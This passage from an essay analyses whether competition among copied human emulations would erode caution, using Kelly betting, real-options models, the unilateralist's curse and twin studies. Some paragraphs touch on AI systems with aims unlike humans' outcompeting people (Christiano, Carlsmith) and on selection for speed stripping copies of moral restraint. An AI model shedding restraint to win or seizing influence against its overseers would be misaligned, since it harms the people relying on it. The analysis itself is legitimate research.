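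The index does not include attitude to risk. A timid trader will hold safer investments but need not disappear, because it also decides how much to save. On this model, competition would select neither against timidity nor for the Kelly rule. The result is therefore less favourable to prudence than the 1992 result, but more favourable to people who simply dislike risk.

This argument may not fit an emulation economy very well. Blume and Easley assume that the total supply of goods stays within fixed bounds, and warn that their conclusions may fail if it grows too quickly. Hanson's economy doubles every month. Emulations near subsistence would also have little to save. The argument also requires that traders can insure against every possible event, but a lineage could not buy insurance against a method of stealing minds that nobody had thought of. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're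 so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* that when markets are incomplete in this way, attitudes to risk can affect survival and the most accurate traders need not win.

In the same paper, markets favour traders who learn from evidence, provided their initial assumptions allow for the truth. Among those traders, the ones with fewer unknowns to estimate do better, because the others lose money while they learn. A trader who kept an open mind would therefore outlast a confident rival who was wrong, but lose to one who was right. With enough confident rivals, one might well have started out right by luck.

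### Selection for patience

Patience has a clearer advantage than any particular attitude to risk. In the logarithmic example, a trader with a discount factor of 0.98 competing against an equally accurate trader with a factor of 0.95 would go from 1% to 99% of the wealth in about 300 periods. The more patient trader consumes 2% of its wealth each period and the other consumes 5%, so the more patient one has more left to invest.

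Hanson argues more broadly in his blog post *Long Views Are Coming* that competition will eventually produce groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He expects those groups to dominate, and they would then stop tolerating avoidable risks to humanity's survival. Animals evolved to plan a chase or a fight, and human foragers did not plan much further ahead. Farmers saved grain for winter and seed for spring only after a lot of cultural selection, and today's organisations can manage modest plans over a few years.

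Hanson calls this a "race to the top" because each firm, family or nation would benefit from learning to plan further ahead, whatever its rivals did. He thinks the main obstacle is that most long-term plans are poor. A failed five-year plan can ruin the planner's career, but someone who writes a bad fifty-year plan may have retired before anyone finds out. Emulations would probably face some of the same difficulty, though their longer lives might make planners easier to hold responsible.

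Hanson suggests that they could also let slower emulations make the long-term choices, a remedy humans lack. Suppose an emulation values a benefit 1% less for each year it experiences while waiting. At human speed, it would value a benefit due in one calendar year at 99% of the same benefit today. At a thousand times human speed, that wait would feel like a thousand years, and it would value the benefit at about 1/23,000 of the same benefit today. In 1994 Hanson noted that if interest rates rose to match the speed of fast emulations, slower ones would be much more tempted to save. Slow emulations might therefore come to own much of the hardware that fast ones used.

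The history in this argument also shows how slow the process has been. By Hanson's own account, nearly all behaviour so far has focused on the short term, even though those who shaped the distant future were by definition the winners. His emulation era would contain many rounds of copying, but it would be brief in calendar time, so there might be few chances to find out which plans for the next century worked.

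Patient emulations might have little freedom to do what they thought right. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that people with longer horizons have to worry more about their rivals. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and make art, but someone who cares about the next decade must keep a job and stay on good terms with others. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will probably last the year but may not last for decades. A lineage that grew 0.1% more slowly per round than an equal rival would be 37% of the rival's size after 1,000 rounds and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

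Hanson complains that most people who claim to take a long view discuss what they want and assume that somebody can control competition. One reader replied that if competition is strong enough, the world ends up in much the same state whatever anyone does now, so it makes sense to concentrate on the cases where competition is weak. This is a reasonable way to decide where effort might help, but it doesn't help a cautious lineage facing strong competition.

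### Competing now and choosing later

A patient lineage might hope to put off its moral questions without falling behind. It could earn, invest and copy itself just as its rivals did, then decide what to do with its wealth once the competition was over. Paul Christiano (2019) describes a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where he considers whether humans could keep up with AI systems that do not share their aims. The assumption is that whatever such a system does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they can later use for any purpose.

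The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. For emulations, the assumption would mean that a lineage with unusual values had no handicap and differed from its rivals only at the end, when it spent what it had gained.

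Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument and discusses exceptions. People who care less than average about the long term will save less and end up with a smaller share of influence over it. He regards this as a one-time loss that doesn't affect the rest of the reasoning. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the idea, replied that even a one-time loss could waste much of the future's potential value if people would have cared more about the long term after thinking about it properly. Christiano also worries that people might hand their resources to an AI system that seemed a good idea at the time, without keeping any influence for themselves.

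Dai objects more generally that an assistant that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real goals with full skill. Christiano answers that he means the preferences the user would hold on reflection. The user would tell the assistant something like "make me money and keep me in control of it." A cautious lineage could give its managers that instruction. It would lose some of the advantage if it also told them to avoid any step it might later regret, because some of those steps would be profitable.

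Dai also notices that people use the assumption in two senses. Sometimes they mean only that a group can gain as much influence as its rivals, and sometimes they also mean that things will turn out well if it does. For option-preserving restraint, the first claim could be true and the second false, since a lineage might win a large share of the world's resources by making exactly the choices it had wanted to leave open.

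The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the assumption in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes it from the problem in Alexander's essay on Moloch, where all the competitors lose something they wanted to keep. In an arms race, for example, every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so all have a reason to agree on limits. Carlsmith considers it harder when one side's values are themselves a handicap and the other side is happy with the result.

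His main example is an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as an end in itself. He calls such agents "locusts", though he came to regret the word. Suppose that burning up a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, however strange, would hesitate to burn it, but a locust would burn it without hesitating. Nobody could persuade the locust to accept a limit, because it wants the burning itself. Locusts differ from the emulations in Hanson's essay that copy themselves wildly and go broke, since a locust would make only the copies that helped it grow.

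Carlsmith lists other handicaps. Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal. Some spend resources on keeping their values from drifting, while their rivals do not care what their successors want. He also suggests that less reflective or cautious agents may have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, if the most competitive strategy involves a great deal of suffering, an agent that thinks about this may hold back, while one that never considers it goes ahead.

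These are possibilities, and Carlsmith does not estimate how large the handicaps would be. He acknowledges that he can imagine whatever rival would do the most damage, and that real competition may never produce it. He also doubts that competitiveness has a single scale, since one type may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Much would depend on whether attack is easier than defence. If a lineage can defend what it already owns with few resources, it can be slower than a locust and still keep its share.

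### What a cautious lineage can put off

The Kelly rule, bet-hedging and the selection of patient traders together make a good case that prudence would survive. The case rests on mathematics and on comparisons with plants and investors, because no one can observe an emulation economy. In all three arguments, success means the growth or survival of a lineage's own wealth or descendants. The case therefore applies to a lineage that avoids steps it considers irreversible, to keep its options open, only if that lineage can compete fully without them.

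Some restraint would pass this test. A lineage that was unsure what its wealth was ultimately for could invest it for centuries without deciding, and might even grow faster than a lineage that had already chosen a purpose and started to spend. Restraint about the means of competing is more expensive. A client who wants a lineage to remove its copies' dislike of their work wants the change made before the contract starts, so a lineage that puts off the decision loses the contract.

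Small losses of this kind might not matter for a long time. If a lineage in the betting example refused one favourable bet in ten on principle, its typical growth would fall from 2.0% to 1.8% a round. A rival that refused none would need about 4,600 rounds to go from 1% to 99% of the wealth. The restrained lineage could make up the difference by saving a little more, just as the patient trader made up for its mistaken beliefs. That would work until it met an equally patient rival with no scruples, or until wages fell too low for it to save more.

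A lineage could also try to make the steps easier to undo. Before editing its workers, it might archive the unedited versions so that later members could restore them if the change turned out to be wrong. It could then accept the contract and pay only for storage. The archive would preserve the lineage's ability to choose, but it would not undo any harm to the copies that had worked in the meantime. It also would not help if the contract required the lineage to destroy something it could not copy.

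## Does waiting cost too much when rivals do not wait?

A lineage that holds back from an irreversible step usually gives up income while it waits. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly for factories and office buildings, starting with a firm that had no rivals. Competition greatly affects whether waiting is worthwhile, and an emulation economy would be highly competitive.

### The value of an unused option

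In a 1994 book, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared irreversible investments to financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Paulsen (2012), in *Essays in Equilibrium Finance*, explains that a firm that invests gives up a valuable option as well as its money, and should wait until the expected earnings cover both. The option is valuable because the investment cannot be undone, and waiting for better information lets the firm invest only if the news is good.

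The same reasoning applies to a lineage deciding whether to alter its workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alteration costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 130 or 80, and that a trial will soon show which. Altering everyone now is worthwhile, with an average profit of 5. But waiting for the trial, and going ahead only if the result is good, brings a profit of 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 15.

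Rivals can make waiting the worse choice even if the alteration is the same and the trial is just as informative. If each rival has a 20% chance of seizing the opportunity during the trial and leaving nothing for anyone else, waiting with one rival is worth 80% of 15, or 12. With four rivals it is worth about 6.1, and with five about 4.9, which is less than the 5 from acting at once. If a lineage also loses 10 whenever a rival seizes the opportunity first, waiting becomes the worse choice with only three rivals.

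### Grenadier's model

Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) analyzes competition among several firms that hold such options. In the model, a fixed number of firms sell the same product. Demand rises and falls at random, and the price falls as total output grows. Any firm can add capacity at any time for a fixed cost per unit, but it can never resell that capacity. Each firm decides how high demand must rise before it expands.

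A firm with no competitors has a strong reason to hold back, because each extra unit lowers the price of everything it already sells. A firm with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth of that loss, and its competitors bear the rest. Each firm therefore gains less by waiting as the number of firms grows.

Paulsen gives a formula for the case where a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage, γ. With *n* equal firms, selling an extra unit at price *P* costs a firm *P*/(*n*γ) by lowering the price of its existing sales. The firm therefore expands at a price that is a fraction 1/(*n*γ − 1) higher than the price at which a very small competitor would expand, where a new unit is expected only to cover its cost. The table uses γ = 1.5 as an illustration.

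| Number of equal firms | How far the price must rise above the break-even level before they expand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

With five competing firms, most of the reward for waiting is gone. If Hanson's 1,000 clans all competed in one trade, the reward would be below 0.1%. The clans would probably specialise, so the reward would depend on how many of them could do the same work.

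Even this may overstate the value of waiting. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, found a flaw in Grenadier's model. Its firms in effect commit in advance to a plan that depends on demand but not on what their competitors do. If a real firm expanded early, the price would fall and its competitors would delay their own expansion, so it would capture some of their opportunities. Once firms can respond to one another, expanding as soon as a unit breaks even is a best reply to competitors who do the same, and the option to wait is then worth nothing, even with only two firms.

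That is only one possible outcome, and Back and Paulsen admit that they do not know how to define the game fully when firms react to each other continuously. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) describes others for two firms. In one, the firms expand at the prices Grenadier predicted. In another, they hold back as much as a monopolist would, because each would respond instantly if the other expanded sooner. This requires each to see exactly what the other is doing, which would be hard to arrange between lineages that could alter their copies in private.

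Novy-Marx also argues that an early firm usually cannot shut a later one out permanently by flooding the market. This strategy works only if demand never grows and equipment never wears out. In a growing market, new opportunities keep appearing, and the smaller firm can expand in time to claim a share of them. A lineage that missed one opportunity might recover in the same way if it could still pay its costs.

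### Who can afford to hold back

Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre (2004), in *Real Options and Strategic Competition*, survey models of this kind and find two broad patterns. In some models, firms rush to invest before their competitors, and the rush uses up the profits. In others, firms tacitly agree to postpone investment, but only when they already earn profits that a rush would destroy. In the survey's central model, firms entering a new industry always rush because they have no capacity and therefore nothing to lose.

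In the same model, established firms can wait when demand is very uncertain or growing fast. An emulation economy might well have both. But emulations whose pay barely covered their hardware would have few profits to protect, so they would be in much the same position as a firm with no capacity. Wealthy lineages could keep to a tacit agreement to go slowly if they had no poorer competitors willing to break it.

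Competing to move first can leave everybody worse off. Boyer and colleagues describe work by Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort on two firms that could adopt a new technology. In some cases, this competition reduced profits so much that both firms would have done better to keep the old technology forever. In a later version of the problem, a firm could be right to invest even though it expected to lose money, because letting its competitor go first would have cost more.

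Paulsen points out, however, that competitive firms still wait for a higher price before expanding when demand becomes less predictable. New capacity limits how far the price rises in good times, but nothing stops it from falling in bad times, so firms need a higher starting price to break even. So firms that bear the losses from their own mistakes still delay somewhat under competition. An emulation lineage would have the same reason to delay an alteration that might bankrupt it, but not one whose likely victims were the altered copies themselves or people outside the lineage.

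### Altering minds before anyone knows the results

Factories are a mild case, because a bad factory does not change what its owner wants. Shulman considers changes to emulation software that raise output but also the risk of insanity or different values. He argues that when incomes are near subsistence, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt them. Enough such changes could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would regard as worthless.

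A cautious lineage could wait only as long as its savings lasted. Suppose its rivals adopt an alteration that raises output from 100 to 105 a round on each unit of hardware. They bid up the rent, as in the earlier superorganism example, and the cautious lineage loses about 5 a round on each unit. With savings of 50 per unit it can wait ten rounds, and with savings of 5 it can wait one. If the alteration drives its adopters mad in the sixth round, only the richer lineage will have lasted long enough to benefit from waiting.

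Insanity would probably show up in a worker's output, but a change of values might not, since a copy could do excellent work while caring about different things. Archives of unaltered copies would help only if somebody still wanted to use them, and the altered copies might be content as they were. A lineage could reduce this danger by keeping a few members unaltered and giving them the power to restore the rest. This small group would need little hardware, but it would have to judge workers who were more productive than its own members and perhaps better at arguing.

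Participants in online discussions of uploading have suggested a faster, cruder way to improve minds, called evolutionary search. It would work like the training experiments Shulman describes, except that operators would make random changes to the copies' minds. The operators could use a change without understanding why it worked. This is dangerous because a change that makes someone more intelligent might also alter their values, and the operators would have little idea how to separate the two effects.

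The method would also deter the people most worried about damaging people or altering their values. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so anyone using the method on their own copies would have to tolerate making a great many damaged minds. The proposal's supporters hope that improved copies might become clever enough to prevent further drift before much had occurred. Long gaps between rounds would give them more time to work on this, but everyone with access to the technology would have to accept the delay.

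Suppose each round of search adds 5% to output, as in the earlier training example, but also has a 2% chance of changing the copies' values in a way the tests miss. After five rounds, output is 28% higher and there is about a 10% chance that values have changed. After 23 rounds, output has tripled and the chance of a change is 37%. A lineage that stopped after five rounds would produce less than half as much as one that completed all 23, and at subsistence wages it could not survive the difference.

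The changes in values might not be random either. If testers reward speed, a copy that no longer stops to ask whether a task is wrong may finish sooner and score higher. Repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring copies would then remove restraint without anyone intending it.

### Risks that fall on everyone

In these examples, a lineage that waits may outlive a reckless rival, but some disasters would ruin both. For example, a practice might let a lineage copy itself 10% faster than its rivals but have a 0.1% chance in each round of ruining everybody, including lineages that refused to adopt it. It could be a training method that occasionally produces someone able and willing to destroy every archive.

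The practice spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in about 97 rounds, by the earlier selection arithmetic. The chance of disaster during that time is at most 1 − 0.999⁹⁷, or about 9%. If the danger is proportional to the number of emulations using the practice, the chance is closer to 5%. So the practice will very probably take over before anything goes wrong. If nobody then stops it, the chance of disaster over the next 1,000 rounds is about 63%.

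Selection offers no protection here because it depends on differences between the groups. The bold group grows faster until the disaster, which destroys both groups. Cautious lineages therefore never gain on their rivals by having been right about the danger.

Selection would be a better safeguard, though still a weak one, if the practice ruined only the copies that used it. If each user faced the risk independently, the bold group would grow each round by a factor of 1.1 multiplied by the share of users who survived. It would gain on the cautious group as long as the risk to each user stayed below about 9% a round, so even a practice that killed one user in twenty every round would spread.

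An intermediate case is a disaster that ruins every user at once and spares everybody else. Any cautious emulations still left would then take over the economy. In an economy with room for a trillion emulations, a cautious group that starts at 99% and faces a 10% disadvantage shrinks to a single member in about 340 rounds. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each round, there is a 71% chance that it has not happened by then. In that case, the cautious would benefit from being right only if they had kept dormant copies in an archive that survived both the disaster and the centuries of commercial decline before it.

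People would also be slow to learn from experience who was right. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the practice is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry exactly this 0.1% risk. After 97 rounds without a disaster, the observer should be only about 52% confident that it is safe. By then nearly everyone would be using it, and they could point out that no disaster had happened.

### One clan is enough

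A single decision can start a disaster, without the many rounds that selection takes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem that arises when many people could each take the same step alone. Their example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, yet the country still had virtually no wild rabbits. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

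In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for all. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic person decides the outcome. If each person has a chance *p* of wrongly favouring a harmful step, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When the true value is −1 and the typical error is 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the step. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is about 58%.

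If 1,000 clans each have an independent 0.1% chance of taking some irreversible step, the chance that at least one takes it is about 63%. The risk is this high even though no clan has outgrown another and the average clan is extremely careful. Even if 900 of the clans would never take the step, the remaining 100 leave a risk of about 9.5%. To bring the total risk down to 1%, all 1,000 clans would need to cut their individual chance from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

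Copying could reduce this danger. The danger depends on the number of independent judgements, and copies of one person who have seen the same evidence will tend to agree. A trillion emulations from 1,000 originals might make far fewer independent mistakes than a trillion different people would. This agreement removes a safeguard when a dangerous project needs the consent of all its workers, as in the earlier example of ten identical copies, but it helps when any single person could do the damage. That benefit would shrink as copies went into different jobs and formed different opinions.

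Bostrom and colleagues think that rational people could avoid much of the harm without talking to one another. Each should judge the action as if everyone else had decided against it, because one person's decision makes a difference only in that case. In their example, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four people, at least 1. A careful person therefore has reason to become more careful as the number of clans grows.

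A private reward for acting first would give competing lineages a reason to ignore that advice. The model leaves out such rewards, since its people disagree only about what is good for everyone. If the first clan to take a step also gained customers or hardware, some clans might take it even though they suspected it was harmful. Over time, selection would worsen the problem by increasing the share of clans with low thresholds for acting, although the first mistake might come long before selection had much effect.

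*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this advice. It argues that history does not support a general rule against acting alone, and quotes a concession to that effect from Bostrom and his co-authors. Bostrom and his co-authors decline to judge some of their examples, such as Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 to tell a colleague that an atomic bomb might be possible. They also recognise the opposite mistake, in which one person blocks something that would have helped everyone. History is a reasonable guide to mistakes that a society can survive and correct, but a much weaker guide to steps that would leave nobody able to record what happened, which are the main concern of option-preserving restraint.

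### When it pays to go second

Cautious lineages might benefit from their rivals' haste. The first lineages to adopt an alteration would test it for everybody else, and a lineage that waited could copy whatever had proved safe. Economists have found conditions under which the advantage of going second makes competitors too slow. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, model two firms considering a new market in which the second to enter benefits from the first one's efforts. Each firm waits, hoping the other will go first, and both enter later than they should.

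Most real markets probably reward both early and late entry. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) models both advantages together. At some levels of demand the firms race to be first, while at others each prefers to follow. For emulations, a cheap alteration that others could easily copy would encourage waiting, while one that let its first user lock up customers or hardware would encourage a race.

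Going second also depends on seeing failures in time. Followers can learn from an alteration that drives workers mad within a few rounds, but not from one that slowly changes what the workers care about. Shulman suggests that some improvements work on only one mind, and a different clan could not copy those. Followers may also learn the wrong lesson. Boyer and colleagues discuss a model by Grenadier in which firms watch one another invest, assume that the others know something, and disregard their own information. A lineage might join such a rush while believing that it was following the evidence.

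A lineage that waits to adopt an alteration can fall behind even if the alteration proves safe. If an alteration makes a lineage grow 10% faster each round and its safety becomes clear after 20 rounds, an early adopter will by then be 6.7 times as large as an otherwise equal rival that waited. The rival can then adopt the alteration and grow at the same rate, but it will not catch up unless it saves more or the early adopter makes a mistake.

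A lineage could fall less far behind its rivals by altering a few copies instead of waiting. If it altered a tenth of its copies, it would be about 57% larger after the same 20 rounds than if it had altered none, assuming that its unaltered copies only replaced themselves. If the alteration failed, it would lose a tenth of its members. The Kelly rule recommends this sort of limited bet, which is a good compromise for a prudent lineage facing a risk to itself. It would not help against a danger to everyone, because one altered copy might be enough to cause the disaster. A lineage with moral objections to the alteration would also have to accept whatever it did to the altered copies.

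Customers might make caution profitable by paying for reliability. Suppose an unaltered worker does 100 units' worth of work on a contract, and an altered one does 105 but has a 1% chance of a breakdown that costs the client 1,000 units. The expected loss is 10, so the altered worker is worth 95 and an informed client will prefer the cautious lineage. If the chance of a breakdown is only 0.1%, the altered worker is worth 104 and gets the job. The two are worth the same when the chance is 0.5%.

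This protection works when the client would suffer the loss and can tell the workers apart. Testing one saved copy very thoroughly and then hiring many duplicates of it, as Shulman suggests, would make it easier to tell them apart. But a client has little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would fall almost entirely on other people.

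## How much could selection change, and how fast?

Competition can change the temperament of a population only if minds differ, copies resemble the minds they came from, and the process lasts long enough. In an emulation economy, it could act first through the choice of whom to scan and whose emulation to copy widely (the initial filter), and later through competition among copies that have come to differ through experience or alteration (continuing selection). The initial filter could make the population much bolder almost at once, but no bolder than the boldest person scanned. Continuing selection could go further, but only if new variants keep appearing and have enough rounds of competition to spread.

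### Where each author puts the weight

In Hanson's 1994 essay, the filter causes nearly all the change, and change slows once the filtering is over. *The Age of Em* also relies on a filter, though mainly for productivity, and Hanson expects it to operate more than once. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, and later ones would be young people who are better at learning. Caplan also describes a filter, in which owners look for docile people to copy.

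Shulman relies on both kinds of selection, but in his account the advantage keeps growing because of continuing selection, through repeated experiments in training. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario also depends on continuing selection, because his uploads give up their abilities one at a time.

The case for prudence depends on continuing selection more than any of these. In the earlier betting example, a lineage that followed the Kelly rule took about 170 rounds to overtake a reckless rival almost completely. People choosing whom to scan would not wait that long. They would judge by past results, and a lucky, reckless candidate might look better than a careful one.

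How much selection reduces caution depends on what investors look for. Suppose caution varies among candidates along a bell curve, and investors choose 1,000 originals from a million candidates. A standard deviation is a unit of distance from the average, and about one candidate in six is more than one standard deviation less cautious than average. If the investors chose purely for lack of caution, their originals would on average be 3.4 standard deviations less cautious than the average candidate. If they chose for productivity, the result would depend on its correlation with caution, which can range from −1 (the most productive are always the least cautious) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the most productive are always the most cautious).

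| Correlation between caution and productivity | Average caution of the originals, in standard deviations | Share of originals more cautious than the average candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 50% |
| −0.1 | 0.3 lower | 37% |
| −0.2 | 0.7 lower | 25% |
| −0.5 | 1.7 lower | 3% |
| −1 | 3.4 lower | Almost none |

Correlations between personality traits and performance at work are usually small, often 0.2 or less. Even if caution had a correlation of -0.2 with performance, about 250 of the 1,000 clans would still be more cautious than average. Hanson's later filter would therefore leave many cautious clans for competition to act on afterwards. Selecting directly for docility, or for willingness to accept very low pay, could instead remove nearly all the variation in that trait at the start.

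### Can exact copying preserve a cautious temperament?

Biological evolution gets much of its new variation from errors in copying genes. Bostrom thinks an advanced society could make such errors negligible. Operators could check several times that a copied upload was identical to the original before running it. Designers of self-replicating machines could encrypt the instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of producing a new variant. Shulman's method of regularly returning copies to a saved state would also stop them from changing as they work. With accurate copying and regular resets, the millionth copy of a cautious founder could start out exactly as cautious as the first.

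Bostrom replies that new kinds of mind would appear anyway. People change as they mature, learn and take up new ideas. Improving one mental ability, or combining modules from different minds, can affect other abilities in ways nobody predicted. He thinks preventing all such changes might require a completely static society, with no personal experiments, enhancement or social reorganisation. He considers such a society undesirable in itself, and it would also close off many of the choices that a cautious founder wanted to keep open.

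A more basic problem is that some of the original people may already have the wrong preferences. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure if it increased their fitness. Exact copying would preserve their temperament too, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical. Even if only one emulation in a million had such preferences, a 10% copying advantage would bring that type to half the population in about 145 rounds, compared with 49 if it had started at 1%.

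In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a version of the earlier safeguard in which unaltered members can restore the rest. Under this "safety pact", a person about to change their own mind gives trusted agents the power to reverse the change if the agents believe the person would not have approved of it beforehand. If the agent is an unaltered copy, it might have only a limited time to act, and it would miss a change whose effects appeared later. Rivals could also gain an advantage by refusing to make such pacts.

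Copies would also diverge even if no one deliberately altered them. Hanson claimed in 1994 that identical twins who live together differ more than those reared apart. He suggested that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different, including in values. In *The Age of Em* he expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. A large clan might therefore produce both bold and cautious branches, whatever its founder was like.

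Such variation could help preserve caution, because experience can make bold people careful as well as the reverse. Suppose that in each round, cautious emulations have a 10% disadvantage and one in 400 copies of each type switches to the other. The cautious share would stop falling at a little under 3%. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of people who choose and instruct AI assistants and imitate more successful users. Each inherited trait had a 0.25% chance of random replacement. With moderately strong selection, no combination of traits took over completely, and the population fluctuated around a typical mixture.

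If conditions later favoured caution, it could spread again from the surviving cautious 3% without anyone having to reinvent it. Until then, cautious emulations would have as little influence as the marginalised minority in Bostrom's argument.

### Old minds and a short era

Employers could not keep using the same minds indefinitely. In 1994 Hanson suggested that emulations might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. In his book he expects brains to become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that within a few centuries of experience an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

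The lineage could then start again from a backup saved at a younger age. This would limit how far values drift, but it could also discard caution that took a long time to learn. An emulation that had seen several fashionable improvements end badly might become wary of the next one. The younger backup would know about those failures only from records, which may not make it as careful as living through them would.

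Hanson's era might also end before selection finishes. He roughly estimates that it would last a year or two, based on past eras (foraging, farming and industry), each of which grew faster than the one before. Minds running at a thousand times human speed would experience 2,000 years in two calendar years. Whether that is long enough depends on how often one type can gain on another. The table shows the advantage a bold type would need to grow from 1% to 99% of the population in two years, calculated with the earlier selection arithmetic.

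| Length of a round | Rounds in two calendar years | Advantage needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| A career of 300 years of experience | 7 | 270% |
| One calendar month, in which the economy doubles | 24 | 47% |
| Ten years of experience | 200 | 4.7% |
| One year of experience | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Most spurs would not count as rounds, because they end without leaving further copies. A type spreads only by adding lasting copies or by taking over hardware that a rival's copies were using. If employers hired mostly as factories built new hardware, the share of a bold type with a 10% advantage would grow from 1% to only about 9% in 24 rounds. If employers instead reviewed all their staff after each year of experience and replaced the less productive, even a tiny advantage would be enough for the bold type to become common.

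A short era therefore favours traits with a large, immediate effect on copying. Willingness to be copied is one such trait, as Hanson's lawyer example shows. The benefits of prudence could arrive too late, depending on how long a round lasts. If each round lasts ten years of experience, the 170 rounds that a Kelly lineage needs would take up most of the era, but with monthly rounds they would take about 14 years. A partial change could also have effects that outlast the era, because whoever held most of the wealth at its end would have the most influence over what came next.

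### What families and twins show about inheritance

Human children resemble their parents only slightly in their attitude to risk. *Intergenerational transfer of time and risk preferences* describes a German survey in which 3,595 people aged 17 to 54 rated their willingness to take risks. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.15 with each parent's answers.

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation between people comes from genes by checking whether identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009) offered 307 identical and 135 fraternal pairs choices between a sure payment and a 50/50 gamble. Genetic differences explained about 20% of the variation. *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* (Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues, 2015) gave 1,199 Japanese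 twins a classic pair of gambles on which many people choose inconsistently, and attributed about a third of the variation to genes.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *Serotonergic Genotypes, Neuroticism, and Financial Choices* puts the share at 20% to 30% for both experimental gambles and the risk in people's real investments. *Polygenic contributions to performance on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* cites a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies and gave figures of 29% to 55% for different kinds of risk. Patience may depend more on upbringing. An Australian twin study by Nathan Kettlewell and co-authors found little genetic variation in patience, and found that family environment had more than twice as strong an effect on patience as on attitudes to risk.

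These figures affect how quickly selection could change attitudes across human generations, but they don't limit how quickly it could do so among copies, because a copied emulation would inherit the effects of the original's genes, upbringing and experience. The twin studies are more useful as evidence about whether copies would diverge. Identical twins often differ in their attitude to risk, so copies that lead separate lives might too. But part of the difference between twins is measurement error, and copies would share every experience until they were copied, so they would probably diverge less than twins do.

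The stability of one person's attitudes over time is a better guide to copying. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* derives a general risk-taking score from 39 measures. Among 106 people retested after six months, the two scores correlated at 0.85, while many individual behavioural tests were less consistent. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures from 579,114 respondents and found that stability varied a great deal with the type of measure, the kind of risk and the age of the respondents.

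By a rough calculation, copying would pass on almost three times as much of a chosen difference in boldness as human reproduction does, without the wait of a human generation. If two unrelated parents are each one standard deviation bolder than average, a correlation of 0.15 with each parent implies that their children will be about 0.3 standard deviations bolder. If an employer picks an emulation that scores one standard deviation bolder on a test with a reliability of 0.85, its copies should be about 0.85 standard deviations bolder. The employer could raise that figure by testing many copies of the same saved state and averaging the results. Inheritance therefore seems unlikely to preserve caution once employers have a reason to select against it.

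They might still select for the wrong trait. *Polygenic contributions to performance on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* notes that different measures of risk-taking correlate poorly and may reflect different mental processes. Someone who gambles freely with money may be careful about health. None of these studies measured willingness to give up a gain because a step might be wrong. Selection for financial boldness might barely change that kind of restraint, unless the two are related in a way nobody has measured.

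### Does boldness help people succeed?

Evidence about ordinary jobs gives modest support to the idea that selection would favour prudence, because Hanson's list of productive traits includes conscientiousness. Appointments to senior posts might favour a different temperament, since candidates often have to outperform many rivals.

Suppose 50 careful and 50 bold trainees compete for one promotion. Both groups' results follow bell curves with the same average, but the bold trainees' results vary twice as much. The best result will come from a bold trainee about 99% of the time, and the worst usually will too. If chief executives are bolder than other managers, this kind of selection could be part of the reason, even if boldness didn't help their firms.

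Copying would make it easier to avoid promoting people for their luck. An employer could restore the winner's state from before the contest, run it a hundred times on similar tasks, and average the results. If the bold trainee had just been lucky, its average would be no higher than anyone else's. Human firms cannot rerun a career, so they probably favour lucky risk-takers more than a careful employer of emulations would. But repeated tests would reveal little about dangers the testers had not thought to include.

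Bold people can also succeed by competing for things that more cautious people give up. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009, published in *Nature* in 2011) models this. Two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that individual gets it and loses nothing. If both do, each loses *c* in the conflict and the stronger one gets the resource. Each estimates the other's strength with some random error and makes a claim if it believes itself to be stronger. An overconfident individual overestimates its own strength.

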